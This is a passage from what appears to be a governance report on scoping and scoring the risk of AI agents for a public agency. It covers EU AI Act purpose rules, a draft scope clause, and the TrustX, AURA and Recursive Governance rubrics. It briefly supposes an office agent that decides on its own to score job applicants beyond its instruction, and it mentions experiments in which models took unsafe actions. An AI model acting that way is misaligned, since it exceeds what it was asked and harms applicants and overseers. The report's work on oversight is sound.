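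In its February 2025 guidelines on the definition of an AI system, the European Commission interprets autonomy as some degree of independence from human involvement. A system meets this condition if it generates an output by itself from information a person typed in. Both versions of the equipment desk's tool would therefore be AI systems, so the definition doesn't distinguish between them.

Intended purpose is simple for a tool that does one job. For a general agent it works roughly like this:

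1. A vendor sells an agent for office work, and its materials mention email, calendars and purchasing. None of these is on the high-risk list, so the agent is not high-risk.
2. If the vendor also advertises the agent for screening job applicants, it has given the agent a listed purpose and takes on the duties of a high-risk provider.
3. If the vendor says nothing about recruitment but an employer sets the agent to screen applicants, the employer has changed the purpose. The law then treats the employer as the provider, with the provider's duties.

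A law based on purpose is hard to apply when an agent picks its own steps, because it may put a system to a use that no person chose. Suppose a manager tells the office agent to "sort out the vacancy in accounts", and the agent decides to score the applicants. The vendor never intended that use, and the manager may not know that it happened. One can argue that the employer changed the purpose by giving such a broad instruction, or that it did not because it never asked for scores. The practical answer is for the employer to block the agent's access to applicants' files unless the employer is prepared to meet the high-risk duties.

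A rule based on a tool's purpose can catch risks that a test of its authority to act would miss. A tool that ranks job applicants and leaves the choice to a manager changes no records and spends no money, so an instrument based only on permissions would rate it low-risk, but a bad ranking can keep someone from getting a job. A rule about purpose also doesn't need a definition of an agent, so it won't go out of date when vendors rename their products.

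But it would not help much at the equipment desk. If the agency were in the EU, neither drafting replies about monitors nor ordering them appears to be on the high-risk list, so giving the tool a purchasing account would not change its classification. The agency's purchasing rules and spending limits would matter far more for the ordering agent than the Act.

The start dates for the Act's high-risk duties have also moved. Duties for the listed uses were due to begin on August 2, 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on July 27, 2026, and postponed them to December 2, 2027. Duties for AI in regulated products now begin on August 2, 2028. Until these duties apply, an organisation that deploys a recruitment agent can't cite them as its safeguard.

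### Matching the choice to the facts

An organisation can combine these choices or make them one after another. US banks had an exclusion in April, and those supervised by the OCC had an extension in November. An organisation in the same position could avoid such a gap by prohibiting agents from taking live actions until the new questions are ready.

That order would suit the equipment desk. The agency has one agent, the purchasing office already has controls for bad orders, and much of the old questionnaire still applies to the messages the agent writes. An extension is therefore less work than a separate instrument and probably no less safe, provided the new answers can raise the rating. Until the agency has written the new questions, the tool can go back to drafting. If the desk later adds a forecasting agent and a supplier's agent that exchange messages with the first one, a separate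 instrument becomes easier to justify.

| Choice | Facts that favour it | Facts that count against it | What has to exist on the first day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude | The instrument's method can't measure what an agent does, and another control covers agents | Nothing else covers agents, or excluded systems feed covered ones | A named document and a named person responsible for agents |
| Extend | There are few agents, and most of the old questions still apply to them | The rating is an average, or the added questions are optional | Questions about authority and autonomy that can raise the rating by themselves |
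| Write a separate instrument | There are many agents, or agents that work with one another | Systems often move between assisting and acting, or the new instrument is only a draft | One point of entry that sends each system to the right instrument |
| Prohibit | Mistakes would be serious and irreversible, nobody can assess an agent, and an assistant does nearly as well | Agents are already in use, or review would be only a click | A definition of what is forbidden, and checks for tools that have gained the ability to act |
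| Cover by purpose | The harm depends mainly on the subject of the decision, such as jobs or benefits | The same purpose can involve very different permissions | A separate check on what the system may change |

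## Writing the scope clause and testing it on one system

The equipment desk's agency has decided to extend its questionnaire. The old questions on accuracy, personal data and staff training become Part A, and the new Part B covers permissions, approvals, undoing mistakes and switching the system off. Officials must now be able to tell from the scope clause when Part A is enough.

A first attempt might read:

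> This questionnaire applies to low-risk generative AI tools that assist staff. It does not apply to fully autonomous systems. The agency will update it as the technology develops.

An official can't know whether a tool is "low-risk" before filling in the questionnaire. The ordering agent "assists staff", as almost any product does, and it isn't "fully autonomous", because a clerk still approves orders above the spending limit. Someone could therefore apply this clause to the agent in good faith. If a colleague instead called the agent fully autonomous, it would get no assessment under the clause. The clause's last sentence also doesn't commit anyone to a date.

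A sound clause has seven parts.

| Part | Wording | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Part A is enough if a person starts each task, the system cannot change a record, send a message or spend money under anyone's account, and a named member of staff checks each output before using it. | Arguments from the product's name or the vendor's description |
| Exclusion | Part A is not enough for any other system. This includes the equipment desk's tool whenever it can update tickets or place orders. | Carrying the drafting assistant's low rating over to the ordering agent |
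| Reason | Part A measures harm that reaches people through something they read. It does not measure harm from an action that takes effect unread. | Following the wording into a result that the drafters did not intend |
| Destination | The system's owner must also complete Part B. Until the head of purchasing and the information security officer have signed it, the system may read but not change anything. | An agent running with no assessment |
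| Triggers | The owner must apply this clause again before making any change on the attached list. If a vendor makes the change first, the owner must switch the new function off until then. | An old approval covering new powers |
| Doubtful cases | The information security officer decides in writing. Until then, the system has read-only access. | A project team judging its own system, or running it while the argument continues |
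| Review date | This clause expires on June 30, 2027. Nobody may approve a system under it after that date. | An outdated clause staying in force because nobody got round to changing it |

The coverage conditions use features that an official can observe. Administrators can list permissions, and a test run shows what starts a task. The hardest condition to confirm is that someone checks each output, since a clerk may send drafts unread. Naming the clerk lets an assessor know whose work to test with planted errors.

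The stated reason helps with cases that nobody foresaw. Suppose a new version of the tool only writes suggested orders into a shared spreadsheet, which the purchasing system imports every midnight. The project team might argue that a list of suggestions isn't a "record", but the stated reason resolves the question because the orders take effect whether or not anyone has read them.

The clause also covers two of the earlier hard cases. The fixed workflow that emails staff isn't an agent, but it goes to Part B because it sends messages. The nightly summariser goes there too, which is a little awkward because the only reason is that no person starts it. An agency with many such tools could let their owners stop after the first question in Part B if the system can't change anything.

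An easy way to test the wording is to give the clause and short descriptions of six or seven systems to two officials who did not help draft it. If they classify the same system differently, the clause needs clearer wording.

### The TrustX rubric

Part B also needs a way to turn its answers into a rating. One candidate is the rubric in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, which scores an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions.

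| Dimension | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | The agent acts, and a person can intervene | Nobody oversees it in real time |
| Decision scope | One task | A whole function | The whole organisation |
| Temporal coupling | Separate actions | Chained steps | Continuous feedback loops |
| Action authority | Reads or advises | Creates or changes content | Completes transactions |
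| System reach | One internal system | Several internal systems | Third-party systems, or systems in several domains |
| Blast radius | One user or a small group | A team or department | The whole organisation or the public |
| Persistence | No memory | Memory within a session | Long-term memory |
| Reversibility | Full | Partial | None, or effects that spread |
| Control authority | Works alone | Supervises other agents | Directs fleets of agents |
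| Data sensitivity | Public or non-sensitive | Internal or confidential | Regulated, or the organisation's most valuable data |
| Aggregation risk | Combines no data | Combines a little | Combines data across sessions or infers new facts |
| Data egress paths | Constrained outputs | Several controlled outputs | Several tools, or routes out of the organisation |

The scores lead to one of three tiers:

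- **Tier 3 (high):** any dimension scores 3, or the agent is at level 5 on Feng and colleagues' autonomy scale.
- **Tier 2 (medium):** the highest score is 2, or the average is at least 1.5.
- **Tier 1 (low):** every dimension scores 1 and the average is below 1.5.

Apart from the autonomy level, the tier is the highest of the twelve scores. The paper says that averaging helps to separate low risk from medium risk, but the average never decides the tier. An average of 1.5 requires at least one score above 1. Scores are whole numbers, so that score is at least 2, which already puts the system in Tier 2 or Tier 3. In Tier 1, the average is always 1.

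Autonomy levels 3 and 4 are also meant to raise a system from low to medium when its scores are "borderline". No set of scores is borderline under these rules, so an organisation that adopts the rubric should decide whether those levels always put a system in Tier 2 or higher.

A maximum rule prevents a form's old questions from outweighing its new ones, but it puts most systems in the higher tiers. The twelve scores can combine in 531,441 ways, of which one gives Tier 1, 4,095 give Tier 2 and the remaining 99% give Tier 3. Real systems aren't spread evenly over these combinations, but the paper's seven illustrative profiles also skew high, with four in Tier 3, three in Tier 2 and none in Tier 1. One of the seven is a coding tool that only suggests text for a developer to accept. Elsewhere the paper gives Tier 1 as the expected tier for such a tool, but session memory and access to confidential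 code put this one in Tier 2.

A read-only assistant that works with regulated data therefore gets the same tier as an agent that moves money. In the paper's examples, though, a decision-support tool, such as one that advises doctors, is in Tier 3 because of its data, while an agent that handles purchases and payments is only in Tier 2. The Tier 2 placement looks like a scoring mistake. The payment agent has a 1 for action authority, the score for a system that only reads or advises, although the rubric gives a 3 for "full transaction execution authority". With a 3, both systems would be in Tier 3.

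TrustX addresses the objection that its rule is too strict and could discourage useful tools. It argues that no number of low-risk properties should offset a single high-risk one, and that developers who hear about a danger early can build safeguards. This is a reasonable defence of flagging the danger, but it doesn't show that every flagged system needs the same controls. Tier 3 controls include third-party validation, continuous monitoring and regulatory reporting, and board approval may also be necessary. A medical assistant that can leak records needs strict limits on data, while a payment agent needs spending limits and a way to recover money. An assessor should record the tier together with the dimension that raised it, so that whoever chooses the controls can fit them to the danger.

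### Three versions of the desk's tool

The table shows scores for the drafting assistant, a version that updates tickets after a clerk approves each change, and the ordering agent. The scores apply if the tool has no memory and the agency treats equipment requests as non-sensitive. The last column gives the result under the State of Oregon's tier table.

| Version | Scores above 1 | Average | TrustX tier | Oregon |
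|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts replies | None | 1.00 | 1 | Lower-risk |
| Updates tickets after approval | Action authority 2 | 1.08 | 2 | Lower-risk |
| Places supplier orders | Action authority 3, system reach 3 | 1.33 | 3 | Lower-risk, if the agency calls its review "appropriate" |

The ordering agent would probably score above 1 on autonomy and reversibility as well. This would raise its average but not its tier, which is already the highest. Oregon's result stays the same throughout because the data, the audience and the official description of the review haven't changed.

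The progression from Tier 1 to Tier 3 depends on the assumption about data. Equipment requests are internal messages containing staff names, so a strict assessor would give even the drafting assistant a 2 for data sensitivity. The first two versions would then both be in Tier 2, although only one of them can change a ticket. If the requests contained regulated data, all three versions would be in Tier 3.

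Under a maximum rule, a new power doesn't change the tier if another score is already as high. An agency that reassesses a system only when its tier changes would miss such cases. The owner should return to the scope clause whenever any of the twelve scores changes.

### The list of triggers

Most of the triggers follow from the dimensions.

| Trigger | Scores likely to change | Example at the equipment desk | Who knows first |
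|---|---|---|---|
| New tool | System reach, data egress | The assistant can search a supplier's catalogue | The AI product's administrator |
| Write access | Action authority, reversibility | The assistant gets a purchasing account | The purchasing system's administrator |
| Removed approval | Autonomy | Small orders no longer wait for the clerk | The desk's manager |
| Schedule | Autonomy, temporal coupling | The tool starts processing requests overnight | Whoever sets the schedule |
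| Memory | Persistence, aggregation | The tool remembers each team's past orders | The vendor |
| Second agent | Temporal coupling, and control authority if one directs the other | A forecasting tool starts reading the tickets | The forecasting tool's owner |
| New model | None | The vendor replaces the model | The vendor |

The last row shows a gap in the rubric. A new model can have the same tools, data and approvals as the old one, so all twelve scores stay the same. But in the experiments on unsafe actions, models with identical tools behaved very differently, and further training changed how a single model behaved. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* recommends reassessment when an agent's capabilities, tools or deployment context change. A new model may count as a change of capabilities, but listing model changes explicitly is safer.

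*Recursive Governance* is stricter. When a provider releases a new version of the underlying model, the organisation suspends the agent until it passes its tests again. A change to the system prompt counts as a change of model. Software compares a digital fingerprint of the current prompt with the registered one and suspends the agent if they differ. This check runs at every use for the riskiest agents and weekly for the least risky. A small public agency may not be able to do this, but it can keep a dated copy of the prompt and ask its vendor for notice of new models.

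The person who knows first, listed in the table's last column, is often not the person who signed the assessment. The clause will work better if each of these people has a simple duty to report. For example, the form for requesting a purchasing account could include a question about whether the account is for a person or for software.

Applying the clause again doesn't always require a full reassessment. If the assistant gains a read-only catalogue search, the owner can record in a few minutes that Part A is still enough. If an agency requires the whole questionnaire for every small change, staff have a reason not to report such changes.

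### Vendor updates

A vendor can give an approved assistant the power to act without anyone in the organisation asking for it. Microsoft did this several times in 2026 with Copilot, the assistant in its office software.

On April 22, Copilot's ability to carry out multi-step actions in Word, Excel and PowerPoint became the default for business customers with a Copilot subscription. Microsoft's *Copilot's agentic capabilities in Word, Excel, and PowerPoint are generally available* (2026) describes the earlier Copilot as "a passive partner" that could answer questions but did badly when asked to change the document. An official's assessment of Copilot as a tool that makes suggestions would no longer have been accurate after this change. The announcement gives figures for higher engagement and satisfaction, but none for mistaken edits.

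Outlook followed within a week, for customers in an early-access programme outside the EU. From April 27, opening Copilot's chat window in Outlook let Copilot act in the user's inbox by default, according to Microsoft's notice to administrators. The change required no action from administrators, and users could switch back to a chat-only mode. A Microsoft support page lists actions Copilot can take on request, including deleting and moving messages and creating inbox rules. The rules deserve particular attention because they keep applying to new messages after the conversation ends.

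Other changes match other triggers. In March, Microsoft announced that Copilot in Outlook could do ongoing calendar work for a user, which resembles the schedule trigger. In August, an agent for administrators became generally available, with access through Copilot's chat. Microsoft says the agent can act with the administrator's existing permissions and that organisations can block it.

A similar update would not, by itself, require Part B under the agency's clause. Between May and June, Microsoft planned to let users write and send email from inside the chat window, again by default. Copilot opens a form there for composing the message, but the user still appears to be the one who sends it.

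These changes are modest compared with an agent that places orders all night. The user still starts most of the tasks, and an edited Word document may do no harm until someone relies on it. The inbox actions are different because a deleted message leaves the inbox before anyone has checked the choice. The announcements show that the product's powers changed, not that any organisation's assessment failed or that anyone was harmed. They also come from one vendor, so they can't show how common the practice is.

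Copilot Chat, which Oregon has pre-approved, is the version for users without the full Copilot licence. Microsoft (2025) announced that Copilot Chat would be able to draw on a user's whole inbox and calendar, rather than a single email thread, and would gain an "Agent Mode" in Word, Excel and PowerPoint. The wider access to email began to roll out in January 2026, and Agent Mode in Word and Excel in March. Oregon published its framework in June, so the state may have taken these updates into account. A later update could still add similar capabilities to a product after it has been pre-approved.

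Copilot changes too quickly for a review date alone to keep the assessment current. One entry in Microsoft's release notes covers the changes from a single week, October 28 to November 3, 2026. New features also reach some users in an organisation before others, so an assessor may test a version of Copilot that can do less than the clerk's.

Someone at the agency therefore has to read the vendor's notices. The Outlook notice makes this fairly easy because it includes a question about whether the change introduces or significantly modifies agent capabilities, with the answer "yes". An agency could treat every such "yes" as a trigger, but it would miss changes whose notices lack the question. The notice about Agent Mode in Copilot Chat has no such question in its compliance section, which mentions only that Anthropic had become one of Microsoft's data processors.

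The product name will also become less informative. Millward (2026) reports in *Home, Code, Autopilot Mark Major Microsoft Copilot Overhaul* that Microsoft is combining chat, software development and autonomous agents in one Copilot. An assessor who finds only "Copilot, approved" in the agency's register would then learn very little about what the system can do.

### Averages and products

Other scoring schemes combine their factors differently, and the method can matter more than the factors. Satta Chiris and Mishra (2025), in *AURA*, score single actions, such as submitting a form, where the TrustX rubric scores a whole agent. Each risk dimension *d* gets a score *s* from 0 to 1 and a weight *u*. If each dimension applies in only one context, the overall score is a weighted average on a scale from 0 to 100:

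100 × Σ(*u*<sub>d</sub> × *s*<sub>d</sub>) ÷ Σ*u*<sub>d</sub>.

In the sample bands, an action scoring below 30 goes ahead automatically, one from 30 to 60 gets some safeguard, and one above 60 goes to a person.

A severe factor can disappear in this average. Suppose the equipment desk's agent is about to order ten laptops that the supplier won't take back. An assessor scores the order 0.1 on consent, autonomy, privacy and knock-on effects, and 1.0 on irreversibility, with equal weights. The overall score is

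100 × (4 × 0.1 + 1.0) ÷ 5 = 28,

so the order goes ahead automatically.

Satta Chiris and Mishra address this by measuring how unevenly the risk is spread. In this example the standard deviation is 0.36, or 72 on their concentration scale of 0 to 100. They recommend a targeted review when the average is low and the spread is high. But the concentration measure is optional and the sample bands use only the average, so an organisation would have to add a rule to hold such an order.

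AURA can also reduce human review as it learns. In the example of a web agent that creates accounts, if a user consistently approves sign-ups, the agent may go ahead with later low-risk ones without asking. At the equipment desk, this would count as removing an approval and would therefore be a scope trigger, even though no manager had decided on it.

*Recursive Governance* multiplies its ten-point impact score (*I*) by its five-point autonomy score (*A*) and adds a score for tools (*T*):

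*R* = 0.6 × (*I* × *A*) + 0.4 × *T*.

Each tool adds between 0.5 points (for reading internal data) and 5 points (for an irreversible change such as a wire transfer). *T* has a limit of 20. Tier 1 is the highest risk, at 28.5 points or more, and Tier 3 is the lowest, at less than 15.2, which is the reverse of TrustX's order.

The limit on *T* stops a harmless system from getting a high rating just because it has many tools. The paper's example is an indexer with 60 read-only tools, which scores 9.2 and stays in the lowest tier. The limit also means that a dangerous tool adds little to the score. A purchasing tool would raise the drafting assistant's score by only 2 points (0.4 × 5), unless someone also re-rated the assistant's impact and autonomy.

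Approval has a much larger effect. If a person approves every action, *A* is 1, and the highest possible score is

0.6 × (10 × 1) + 0.4 × 20 = 14.

A trading agent with the maximum impact and every available tool would therefore stay in the lowest tier as long as someone clicked "approve" each time. This puts a lot of trust in human review.

A one-point change in the impact score can move the equipment desk's agent into a different tier. Suppose the agent has one tool from each of the four severity classes, so *T* is 9, and people see only the exceptions, so *A* is 4. It scores 15.6 with an impact of 5, which puts it in the middle tier, but lowering the impact to 4 reduces the score to 13.2 and puts it in the lowest. Two officials could easily differ by one point when rating the impact of a wrong equipment order.

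### Whether the scores predict harm

None of the three papers reports a test of its ratings against real outcomes. The seven TrustX profiles describe typical systems, not specific ones followed over time. Satta Chiris and Mishra give one sample case and list its benefits, such as fewer unintended registrations, without measurements. *Recursive Governance* includes a simulation of 17 invented agents with synthetic data. It shows that the calculations work as designed, but it can't show whether agents in the top tier cause more harm, because the scores and the failures were both chosen for the simulation.

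To get better evidence, two assessors could start by separately scoring the same 20 or 30 agents. If they often disagree, the tiers can't predict much. Testing the tiers against outcomes would require far more agents. If 5% of medium-tier agents and 10% of high-tier agents had a serious incident in a year, a study would need roughly 430 agents in each tier to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level.

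No equipment desk could run such a study, but a state government or a banking regulator might be able to if its agencies or banks recorded their data in the same way. For each system, they would have to keep every individual score, the dates of any changes and a list of incidents, including those caught in time. Nobody could use a register that keeps only the final tier to compare a maximum rule with an average or to find out which dimensions matter.
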